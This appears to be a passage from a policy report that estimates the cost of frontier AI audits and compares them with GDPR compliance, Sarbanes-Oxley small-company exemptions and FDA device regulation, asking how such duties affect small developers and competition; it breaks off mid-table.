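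Goyal and colleagues say that their three tasks don't represent all audits. Better methods might also get higher scores from the same resources, so the reported scores are a minimum. The study is most useful to lawmakers as a warning against setting one level of access for every audit.

### Cheaper models, longer tests

One trend is lowering the price of testing while another is raising it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

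Meanwhile, the tests have to get longer. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (Fox, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. If the computing needed for a test grows in proportion to the length of the task, a 13-fold fall in price and a 10-fold rise in length almost cancel out.

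The 13-fold fall helps followers more than leaders because it applies to a fixed level of ability, which newer and cheaper models can reach each year. An auditor of a leading developer has to test the newest model at its current price, on tasks that earlier models couldn't do, so the computing bill may well rise. An auditor of a follower whose model matches last year's leaders can use last year's tests on a model that is much cheaper to run.

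People still have to build the new tests, and their time isn't getting cheaper. The tasks behind the original time-horizon measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in February, and rapid AI progress has forced METR to develop longer ones. If an auditor has to pay five experts $100 an hour each to complete a task so that it knows how hard the task is, a one-hour task costs $500 to calibrate and a 27-hour task costs $13,500. AI can't yet take over the design work. METR asked models to devise new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

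### An estimate for AAL-1 and AAL-2

The estimates below are for one audit of one developer and leave out repairs and delay. The lowest daily rate is roughly what a METR researcher cost in 2024. The higher rates would apply to commercial auditors that pay salaries closer to those at frontier developers. Audit lengths follow the ranges Brundage and colleagues proposed, but the team sizes are guesses.

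| | AAL-1 low | AAL-1 middle | AAL-1 high | AAL-2 low | AAL-2 middle | AAL-2 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors × days each | 3 × 20 | 4 × 40 | 6 × 60 | 5 × 60 | 8 × 100 | 12 × 200 |
| Daily rate | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Auditor fees | $0.12m | $0.64m | $2.16m | $0.60m | $3.20m | $14.40m |
| Computing power | $0.04m | $0.32m | $0.80m | $0.40m | $1.20m | $4.00m |
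| Developer's staff time | $0.09m | $0.24m | $0.54m | $0.45m | $1.20m | $3.60m |
| Secure access | $0.02m | $0.10m | $0.30m | $0.15m | $0.50m | $2.00m |
| **Total** | **$0.27m** | **$1.3m** | **$3.8m** | **$1.6m** | **$6.1m** | **$24m** |

For AAL-1, the low computing figure is the cost of running the whole agent leaderboard once, the middle figure is the cost of running it eight times, and the high figure is twice the bill for METR's inquiry. For AAL-2, the low, middle and high figures are one, three and ten times that bill. Staff costs are based on one day of the developer's employees' time, at $3,000, for every two days the auditors work. The secure access figures have the least evidence behind them, but they are too small to change the totals much.

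Auditor fees are the largest item in every column, so the totals depend mainly on how many people an audit needs and for how long. In METR's inquiry, by contrast, computing cost more than labor. The high AAL-2 figure is probably an overestimate for most developers, since it is almost three times what METR spent on all its work in 2024. An Illinois audit could cost less than the low AAL-1 figure if the auditor did no model testing and only compared the developer's documents with its practice.

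### Three developers, three burdens

Whether these amounts are a lot depends on the developer's budget. The table below assumes annual budgets of $20 billion for a leading developer, $500 million for a well-funded entrant, and $20 million for a small developer of open-weight models. The $20 billion is a round figure. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round, enough to spend $20 billion a year for six years, but fundraising is only a rough guide to spending. Each cell gives the low, middle and high estimates.

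| Developer | Annual spending | AAL-1 audit as a share of spending | AAL-2 audit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $20 billion | 0.001%, 0.007%, 0.02% | 0.008%, 0.03%, 0.12% |
| Well-funded entrant | $500 million | 0.05%, 0.26%, 0.76% | 0.3%, 1.2%, 4.8% |
| Small open-weight developer | $20 million | 1.4%, 6.5%, 19% | 8%, 31%, 120% |

Either audit would be a small expense for the leading developer. OpenAI already uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems, according to TNW, so even the most expensive AAL-2 audit would cost little compared with its existing safety work.

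The well-funded entrant could afford an AAL-1 audit easily and an AAL-2 audit without much trouble. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. A mid-priced AAL-1 audit would add 1% to 3% to that, and a mid-priced AAL-2 audit 6% to 12%. Few investors would abandon a promising company over the cost of an AAL-1 audit, but the cost of an AAL-2 audit could affect a company that was already short of money.

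An AAL-2 audit at the middle estimate would take almost a third of the small developer's budget for the year. The small developer would probably pay less than that, because it has fewer staff and systems and no secret weights to protect. But even if it paid the lowest AAL-2 price and the leading developer paid the highest, its burden would be about 67 times heavier than the leading developer's.

If a rule made the entrant wait four weeks for an audit before its first release, the entrant would spend about $38 million while it waited, more than six times the middle price of an AAL-2 audit. Not all of that would be wasted, since staff could work on the next model. The small developer would spend about $1.5 million in that time, slightly more than the middle price of an AAL-1 audit.

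A company that spends $20 million a year can't pay for a $50 million training run, so a law that covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power would normally not apply to it. The company would face these audit costs if it found a much cheaper way to build a capable model and the law covered models based on their capabilities instead.

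## Did European privacy law help large firms at the expense of small ones?

No frontier audit mandate is in force yet, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an earlier case of costly duties that fell on large and small companies alike. Within days of the GDPR becoming enforceable on May 25, 2018, the largest suppliers of the services that websites buy to sell advertising and measure their audiences gained market share. Most of that gain had disappeared by the end of the year.

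### What the law requires

The GDPR applies to organizations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign companies that target them. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data. It must keep no more data than it needs, protect what it keeps, report breaches, and let people see, correct, delete or move their data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Several of these duties have a large fixed cost, because the company has to work out what data it holds, document how it uses the data, and prepare a procedure for breaches. The cost of answering people's requests grows with the number of customers.

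Organizations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt from the record-keeping duty, unless their use of data is likely to pose a risk to people. The EU's data protection authorities pointed out that most businesses use some data in this way, according to a summary by the law firm EM Law (2025). The exemption therefore helps few of the companies it appears to cover.

In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise the limit to 1,000 employees, with exceptions for high-risk activities (Le Monde Informatique, *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, must still formally adopt the package that contains the change (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expects the change to achieve "barely anything". Companies will still have to work out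 whether their activities are high-risk, and many will keep the records anyway because they need them to manage their data. A broader reform of the GDPR is also under negotiation.

### What websites did in the first week

Website owners usually rely on outside companies, called web technology vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors, host videos or add social media buttons. Many of these vendors collect personal data about visitors. Under the GDPR, owners could be fined for sharing data with them unlawfully, so each vendor became a legal risk.

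In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) measured how website owners responded. They took the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. After they removed duplicates and sites that never loaded, more than 27,000 remained. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. They did this 14 times between May 23, just before the deadline, and early December 2018.

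One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. Three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline, so most site owners apparently waited until the last moment.

To see which vendors lost out, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

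Each s is one vendor's percentage share of all the links between websites and vendors. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 vendors scores 100. The index rose by 17% because the leading vendors lost a smaller proportion of their customers than the rest did. It would not have changed if every vendor had lost the same proportion.

The table shows the four largest categories. The last column covers sites that used both the leading vendor and a competitor before the deadline and had dropped one of the two a week later.

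| Category | Vendors per site after 1 week | HHI after 1 week | HHI at end of 2018 | Leading vendor | How often sites kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14% | +17% | +1% | – | – |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | +6% | Google's ad platform | 98.9% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | −2% | Google APIs | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | +6% | 0% | Google Analytics | 93.5% |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −4% | Facebook | 87.2% |

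With all vendors treated as one market, the concentration index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is still very low. The changes within categories are more informative, because a video host does not compete with an advertising exchange. Audience measurement was already highly concentrated, and its index rose by 239 points, at a time when American regulators looked closely at mergers that added 100.

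Google and Facebook also lost customers. The share of sites using Google's ad platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, a relative drop of about 9%. Over the same week, the other advertising vendors together lost about 27% of their links to sites, so Google's share of the category rose from roughly 14% to 17%.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because foreign sites with European visitors also had to obey the GDPR, and some owners changed how they treated all visitors. Johnson and colleagues also had only one measurement from before the date the law became enforceable. But a sudden drop on that date is hard to explain without the law.

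Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with different data in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the deadline and six months after it, which fills the gap in the earlier measurements. Every major vendor lost ground, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and audience measurement. They observed the sites from the United States, where the GDPR doesn't protect visitors, so they measured how far the law's effects had spread, while Johnson and colleagues observed sites as a European visitor would. Because the two studies agree, Google's gain is unlikely to have come from the way either team collected its data.

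### Why the leading vendors kept their customers

Website owners, not their visitors, chose the leading vendors, so visitors' consent does not explain the result here. Economists had expected privacy law to favor large companies through consent, because people might agree to share data with a company they knew and refuse an obscure one. But the index rose by 25 points both among sites with a known consent tool and among those without one. Few sites listed their vendors where visitors could easily see them.

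Owners might have favored a large vendor because they trusted it to comply with the law or because its product earned them more money. Johnson and colleagues can't fully separate these motives, and they find some evidence for each.

Legal risk affected both market concentration and how many vendors sites dropped. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to use personal data, compared with 6% among the others. Sites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors, probably because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. An owner with few European customers would be risking a large fine for a small part of the business.

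However, Google and Facebook were harder to use lawfully than some other vendors. In 2018 neither had joined the advertising industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so website owners had to send them separate signals. Owners kept using them anyway, which suggests that the value of the product mattered a lot in their choice.

*Privacy & market concentration* (2020), an earlier draft of the same study, includes a mathematical model in which concentration rises without any role for trust. A website's expected profit is

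(1 − φ − 0.04α)R − P

where R is the site's revenue, φ is the share of revenue that goes on producing whatever the site sells, P is what it pays its vendors, and α is the owner's estimate of the chance of being caught and fined 4% of revenue. If α is 10%, the expected fine is 0.4% of revenue. The fine makes every vendor's service slightly less valuable to the site. Vendors with low costs can still sell at a profit, but those with the highest costs, which are also the smallest in this model, drop out. A rule can therefore concentrate a market even if buyers have no opinion about which supplier is more trustworthy.

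Leading vendors did not do better in every category. In native advertising (advertisements designed to look like part of the page), sites that dropped either the leader, Taboola, or a competitor usually dropped Taboola, though there were only 23 such cases. Johnson and colleagues also found that, excluding Google and Facebook, concentration across the whole market fell by 6%. So during that first week, the GDPR helped Google and Facebook relative to all other vendors, including other large companies.

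### Why most of the effect faded

By the end of 2018, the average site had as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration was back to its old level. The main exception was advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was still 6% more concentrated.

Weak enforcement probably contributed. Regulators criticized the industry but did not fine anyone in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their use of cookies, the small files that identify a visitor's browser. In a survey, 21 of the EU's 30 data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. In the model, concentration falls again as site owners come to think a fine is less likely. Sites with visitors in countries with stricter regulators also added back slightly fewer vendors.

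The law may still have had an effect after vendor use returned to its old level. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and without the GDPR it might have kept growing. The December figures are also much harder to interpret than those for the first week, because new services were appearing and the advertising industry had released its consent system just before the deadline. The study ends in December, so it can't show what happened once regulators began to issue large fines.

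Johnson and colleagues also did not observe prices, so they can't say whether Google or Facebook used a larger market share to charge more. The fall in vendor use was partly what lawmakers wanted. A visitor whose data went to 12 companies instead of 14 had a little more privacy, and measures of market concentration don't capture that benefit.

### Investment, apps and profits

Studies of other markets mostly agree that the GDPR was harder on small or new companies, though they measure different kinds of harm.

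*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, studied new entry by comparing venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It estimated that the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These figures cover only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. American deals are also an imperfect baseline, because American startups with European customers had to follow the law too.

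In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that after GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left and the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The fall in entry is the more worrying result, because nobody can tell before launch which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and some of the missing apps may have depended on practices the law was meant to stop.

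The cost of using data also rose. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied the customers of a large cloud computing company over seven years. Compared with similar American firms, European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. A 20% rise in the price of data would have had roughly the same effect, although the effect varied widely between firms.

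*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world that depended on European customers to different degrees, and estimated that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2%. Since profits fell much more than sales, higher costs were probably a bigger problem than lost customers. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies were hardly affected. This is the most direct evidence that the burden depended on size, but the estimates cover the law as a whole and don't separate out the effect of paperwork.

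Not every study found damage. According to the 2020 draft by Johnson and colleagues, Lefrere and colleagues found that online publishers used fewer vendors after the GDPR but produced no less content. So the publishers seem to have coped with the law better than the small vendors they dropped. Zhuo and colleagues found no effect on connections between internet networks, but vendors account for so little internet traffic that this result is weak evidence about how the law affected them.

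### Which of these effects an AI audit would repeat

The GDPR could hurt small companies in three ways. They had to pay for compliance, their customers could switch to more trusted suppliers, and they lost access to data. An audit requirement would also impose compliance costs and could also drive customers to more trusted suppliers, but it would largely avoid the loss of data.

An audit does not restrict what data a developer may collect or train on, so we can learn little about audits from the fall in data storage. The app, venture capital and profit results combine the effects of lost data and compliance costs, so it would be a mistake to predict from them that frontier audits would halve the number of new developers.

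The compliance cost applies more directly to AI audits, but the GDPR covers millions of organizations, most of which pose little danger, while the Illinois audit duty will cover only a handful of large developers. Average percentage effects like those in the GDPR studies would mean little for so few companies.

An audit duty would also be easier to enforce than privacy law. A regulator has to investigate a website to discover that it is sharing data unlawfully, while Illinois will notice if a developer doesn't submit its audit report. Companies are therefore less likely to stop taking the law seriously, so any effect it has on competition is less likely to fade.

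The loss of customers is the hardest effect to predict. Website owners dropped small vendors partly because the owners could be fined. Under the Illinois law, the penalty for a missing audit falls on the developer, so a business that buys access to a model has less reason to avoid a small supplier. Dropping one of 14 vendors is also easier than replacing a model that a company has built its product on. But a bank or hospital that worries about lawsuits and its reputation may decide that a well-known developer is the safest choice.

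An audit report could counter that preference by making a little-known developer more credible. Exempting entrants from audits spares them the cost, but if every incumbent has an audit report and no entrant does, cautious customers have one more reason to choose an incumbent. An exempt developer might therefore lose sales unless it volunteers for an audit that customers accept as equivalent.

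## What happened when small companies were spared a Sarbanes-Oxley audit?

The United States requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor check their financial controls, and it exempts most smaller ones. This rule is a closer parallel to the Illinois law than European privacy rules are, because both require an audit and base the exemption on size. The exemption has saved small companies money. But exempt companies report weak controls far more often than others and take longer to fix them, and some companies held down their own market value to stay exempt.

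### Two checks on the same controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, which are the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in a company's accounts. One example is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it in the books.

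- Under **Section 404(a)**, managers assess the controls every year and publish their conclusion. They can't call the controls effective if they know of even one material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts.
- Under **Section 404(b)**, the company's outside auditor tests the controls and publishes its own opinion of them. This is called an attestation.

Small companies are exempt only from 404(b). Their managers must still assess the controls, and an outside auditor must still audit their financial statements. During that audit, the auditor has to learn how the controls work and tell the company in writing about any serious weakness it notices. It doesn't have to test the controls thoroughly or publish an opinion on them.

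For an AI developer, the equivalent of 404(a) would be a yearly statement by managers on whether the company had followed its safety framework, and that of 404(b) would be a compliance audit. Illinois doesn't require smaller developers to have a framework, so its exemption removes much more oversight than the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption does.

### How a delay became a permanent exemption

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, measures a company's size mainly by its public float, the market value of the shares not held by insiders. Companies with a float of at least $75 million had to obtain attestations starting in late 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, which it thought would have more trouble preparing.

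Congress permanently exempted those companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, before any of them had been required to comply. Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put their number at about 5,500, or 61% of all public companies, in *Internal Controls* (2013).

Two more exemptions followed. In 2012 Congress gave newly listed companies up to five years of relief if their annual revenue stayed below a limit, which is now $1.235 billion. They lose the relief early if they borrow heavily or their float reaches $700 million. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million. The SEC was thinking of businesses such as biotechnology firms, which may spend years developing a product before selling anything.

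The table shows the rules that applied in 2026 and the SEC's figures for 2024. The SEC names the three groups according to how quickly each must file its reports.

| Group | Public float | Annual revenue | Attestation required? | Share of companies | Share of total float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | $700 million or more | Any | Yes | 35.4% | 98.8% |
| Accelerated filers | $75 million to $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes, except newly listed companies with relief | 12.7% | 0.5% |
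| Non-accelerated filers | Below $75 million | Any | No | 51.9% (with the row below) | 0.7% (with the row below) |
| Non-accelerated filers | $75 million to $700 million | Below $100 million | No | | |

A listed company with a float of $5 billion and no sales therefore needs an attestation, usually within about two years of listing, but an independent AI developer with the same value and no sales is exempt from the Illinois audit. The SEC's revenue test exempts companies with little revenue only if their float is below a cap, so it excludes companies that investors already value highly.

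### What the attestation costs

In 2006 GAO reported that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the $0.13 that the largest paid. These figures include the ordinary audit of the financial statements, so they show that audits in general cost small companies more relative to their revenue, but not how much the attestation added.

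GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) comes closer to isolating the audit's cost. GAO followed a sample of companies from 2019 to 2023, some of which outgrew the exemption. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost the exemption, and generally leveled off the year after.

The sample was random but had only 98 companies, and GAO warns that the results can't be generalized to all public companies. Auditors don't usually bill separately for the attestation, so GAO had to use total fees. A company that outgrows an exemption has usually become larger, which would raise its audit fees anyway. But fees leave out the time employees spend answering the auditor's questions.

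Other estimates are similar or lower. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption, cites the agency's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year in total attestation costs and a 2017 study's estimate of about $100,000 for the increase in audit fees alone.

A cost of $219,000 is 0.22% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $1 billion. The middle estimate for an AAL-1 frontier audit was $1.3 million, which is 0.26% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million Illinois threshold. So a basic frontier audit would cost the smallest developers covered in Illinois about the same share of revenue as an attestation costs the lowest-revenue companies that American accounting rules cover.

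The fixed cost may even be higher for a small company. One study in GAO's 2025 review found that large companies had built more sophisticated control systems, which reduced the auditor's work. Auditors of smaller companies sometimes had to do more testing. Similarly, an AI incumbent with organized logs and test records would likely be easier to audit than a startup whose records are scattered.

### A cheaper audit for every company

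Regulators also cut the cost by changing the audit itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. The board published its first standard for auditing controls in 2004, and audit fees rose steeply as companies began to comply.

In 2007 the board replaced the standard, dropping procedures it considered unnecessary and bringing the auditor's work into line with the SEC's guidance for managers. Auditors were to concentrate on the parts of the accounts where a serious error was most likely, and to do less at companies with simple operations. They were also to combine the audit of the controls with the audit of the financial statements, so that one set of tests could support both opinions.

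SEC staff found in 2011 that compliance costs, including audit fees, had fallen significantly after the change. GAO found that these costs had fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004. The new standard was not the only cause, because some of the early spending was a one-time expense and companies got better at compliance with practice. But the SEC staff thought the approach was promising enough to recommend against exempting companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million, and they wanted regulators to keep making the audit more efficient instead.

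A cheaper audit has a clear advantage over an exemption because it reduces the fixed cost while still examining every company. Illinois could make its audits cheaper, because its law doesn't spell out the "best practices" that auditors must follow. Whoever defines those practices will strongly influence the price. Experience with accounting audits also suggests that fees will be higher in 2028, the first year of Illinois audits, than in the long run.

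### What the exemption cost investors

Managers of exempt companies report much weaker controls. The table gives the SEC's figures for material weaknesses in each of the three groups.

| Group | Reported a material weakness in an average recent year | Reported one in each of the four years to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 5% | 0.4% |
| Accelerated filers | 16% | 4% |
| Non-accelerated filers (exempt) | 42% | 25% |

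The last column suggests that exempt companies are slow to fix weaknesses. Among the exempt companies that reported a weakness in 2024, more than two-thirds had reported one every year for four years. The proportion was about 30% for accelerated filers and 11% for large accelerated filers.

Size explains some of this difference. A company with three people in its accounts department can't easily have different people approve payments and keep the books, whether or not an auditor tests its controls. But the figures may also understate the problem, because they rely on managers to find and disclose weaknesses in their own controls. The SEC staff's 2011 study found that, at companies with attestations, auditors' tests had generally uncovered weaknesses that managers had not disclosed.

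*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates how many exempt companies with hidden weaknesses wrongly reported effective controls between 2007 and 2014, and what happened to those companies' earnings and share prices. The exemption saved about $388 million in audit fees. But companies that left hidden weaknesses unrepaired earned about $719 million less than they otherwise would have, and share prices were slow to reflect about $935 million in lost value.

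The two costs shouldn't be added together, because when a share price falls late, people who bought before the fall lose money but those who sold to them gain. The lower earnings are a real loss, and on these estimates they alone were almost twice the savings. All the figures depend on how well the researchers identified unreported weaknesses.

The evidence on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is less clear. GAO found that exempt companies generally restated at a higher rate than other companies between 2005 and 2011. But the difference was probably modest, because exempt companies made up 62% of the companies that restated (2,834 of 4,536) and 61% of all public companies in 2010.

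In its 2025 report, GAO examined 100 companies that had restated their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 others. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that the exemption did little harm. A recent study described by the SEC compared companies newly exempted by the 2020 revenue test with companies that still needed attestations. Many of the newly exempt companies stopped getting attestations, but the study found no significant change in the quality of their financial reports or in how often their managers disclosed material weaknesses.

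This comparison handles differences in company size better than the figures in the table do. However, it relies on disclosures by managers, which are a poor way to detect weaknesses that managers have missed. These companies also had little revenue to account for, and most had recently been through an attestation, so their controls may not have had time to deteriorate. The study is a good reason to doubt that every small company needs the audit, but it can't show what would happen at larger companies or over a longer period.

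### Few exempt companies volunteered

An exempt company can still pay for an attestation if it thinks investors will reward it, but few do. The SEC estimates that up to about 7% of exempt companies volunteered between 2005 and 2011, and fewer than 6% in 2024.

This weakens the case that exempt AI developers would seek audits to win customers' trust. Most exempt companies apparently decided that an attestation would cost them more than it brought in. They had little reason to consider benefits to others, such as greater public confidence in the stock market.

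Volunteering may have been less attractive because investors could not easily see which companies had done it. In 2013 GAO urged the SEC to consider requiring companies to state clearly whether they had obtained an attestation, because investors might otherwise misunderstand a company's status. The SEC replied that investors could already work this out from available information. A voluntary AI audit would be worth more to a developer if customers could easily see who had one.

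### Companies that stayed small on purpose

The $75 million line gave companies near it a reason not to grow. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, studied small companies in 2004, when those above the line had to comply with all of Section 404 and those below could wait. Some companies had pushed their float down to get under the line, so companies just above and just below it could not be compared as if they were otherwise alike.

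Iliev avoided this problem by sorting companies by their float in 2002, before they had reason to manipulate it. Section 404 led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, but it also raised their costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. These results come from the expensive first version of the audit and include the cost of the managers' own assessment.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examines how companies stayed small. Exempt companies invested less than control groups, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these can hold down a company's float.

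A company that passes up a good investment to avoid an audit may lose far more than the audit would have cost. Estimates of audit fees leave out this loss, which falls on the growing companies that a small-company exemption is meant to help.

An AI developer could easily plan a training run to stop just short of a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Staying just below a revenue threshold of $500 million would mean turning customers away, and few developers would do that to save $1.3 million. Developers would be more tempted if the audit cost several times more or if many other duties began at the same revenue.

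### Did the exemptions bring in more companies?

Supporters of lighter rules hope that more companies will list their shares if listing costs less. The number of companies filing annual reports on the standard US form fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, according to the SEC, even though Congress and the SEC widened the exemption three times in those years.

The decline might have been steeper without the exemptions. But it has other explanations, including more takeovers of private companies, more private capital for companies that don't want to list, and large investors' growing preference for mature private companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about its proposal, calls the evidence that lower compliance costs produce more listings "mixed at best".

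A startup can compete with a public company for customers without listing its shares, so even a large increase in listings wouldn't prove that the exemption had increased competition. The accounting record is therefore much better evidence about the costs of an audit than about its effect on market entry.

### The 2026 plan to exempt most of the rest

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the main threshold from $75 million to $2 billion. Only companies that had a float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and had filed public reports for at least five years would need an attestation. All other companies would be exempt, whatever their revenue.

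The number of companies that need an attestation would fall from about 2,740 to 1,146. The SEC expects the whole package, which also reduces disclosure requirements for smaller companies, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million a year in fees and are lobbying to protect them. Divided among the 1,596 newly exempt companies, $400 million is about $250,000 each, close to GAO's estimate.

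The SEC makes a reasonable case that the current thresholds are out of date. The $700 million threshold for large companies covered 18% of public companies in 2005 and covers 35% today. A $2 billion threshold would cover about 19% of companies and 93.5% of the market's total float. The newly exempt companies would be larger than those exempt today, so more analysts and journalists would watch them, and their controls are less likely to be weak. The two-year rule would also keep a brief jump in the share price from triggering an audit.

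Georgiev supports simpler categories but opposes the plan. He objects most strongly to the five-year rule, which would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, an energy company that General Electric spun off, has a float of $144 billion, annual revenue of about $38 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already obtains an attestation every year, but the rule would exempt it because it has been filing reports as a separate company for less than five years.

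Georgiev also argues that the share of the market covered is the wrong measure, because an investor who owns stock in an exempt company is not protected by audits of other companies. He questions the SEC's legal authority as well. Congress designed the relief for new companies as a temporary step toward full regulation, and the plan would make lighter rules the permanent norm.

The SEC concedes that some companies might stay below $2 billion to avoid the extra cost. It also expects the smallest companies to face more competition, because they would lose their advantage once much larger rivals had the same exemption. A very wide exemption can therefore be worse than a narrow one at helping entrants compete.

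The public comment period closed on July 20, 2026. The proposal was still pending at the end of October, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

A five-year grace period would suit AI especially badly. A company founded on the day ChatGPT was released would still have been exempt four years later, in November 2026, and could have built several generations of frontier models by then without an audit. A spin-off can also restart the grace period, as the GE Vernova case shows. Illinois's affiliate rule has a similar gap, because it counts only a laboratory's own revenue once the laboratory has fully separated from its parent.

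### Who bears the risk

Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company without an attestation, or offer less for them. The SEC acknowledges that investors with less information may offer less, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money. The company would then pay part of the cost of its own weak oversight. Investors can also limit their losses by owning shares in many companies, and they can't lose more than they paid for the shares.

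This protection is incomplete, because investors can't adjust the price for a weakness that nobody has found, and employees who never bought a share can lose their jobs in an accounting scandal. Still, most of the people the exemption puts at risk have agreed to take some risk and expect a return for it.

A business that buys access to an AI model is in a similar position, since it can ask for an audit report or choose another supplier. People hurt in a cyberattack or by a biological weapon that the model helped someone create have made no such choice and can't demand a lower price from the developer. A small developer may also be unable to compensate them afterward, because a catastrophe on the scale the Illinois law covers could cost more than the whole company is worth.

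Lawmakers can also measure how much investor money an accounting exemption puts at risk. Under the SEC's plan, the exempt companies would account for 6.5% of the market's total float, and their shareholders could lose no more than that. A small AI developer's share of industry revenue does not limit the harm its model could do.

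## What do medical device rules show about sorting by risk instead of size?

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much evidence a medical device needs by how badly it could hurt a patient, so a small company with a dangerous product must meet the same standard as a large one. The maker's size affects only the fees. Small companies submit about half of the applications for moderate-risk devices, but they seem less likely to introduce the first high-risk device of a new type. Europe also sorts devices by risk but leaves most of the checking to private assessors, and it had too few assessors when it tightened its rules.

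### Three classes and four routes to market

Since 1976 the FDA has grouped devices into types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and put each type in one of three classes.

- **Class I** is for low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing. For most of them the maker only has to register its facility.
- **Class II** is for moderate-risk devices, such as soft contact lenses. They usually need 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law.
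- **Class III** is for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. They generally need premarket approval.

A company with a new medical device first identifies its type. If that type is exempt from review, the company can register and start selling. If it needs 510(k) clearance, the company must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which may be a competitor's.

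A product that resembles nothing on the market starts in class III. Since 1997, its maker has been able to file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the device in a lower class, on the grounds that ordinary controls are enough to keep it safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later companies can compare their products with that device. If the risk is too high, the maker must apply for premarket approval and supply its own evidence, usually from clinical trials.

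The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 through September 2027. The times are for applications submitted in fiscal year 2024. Premarket approval times come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), and the rest come from its *Performance Report to Congress*.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's target | Result |
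|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt class I device | None | None | No review | – |
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days | 139 days on average |
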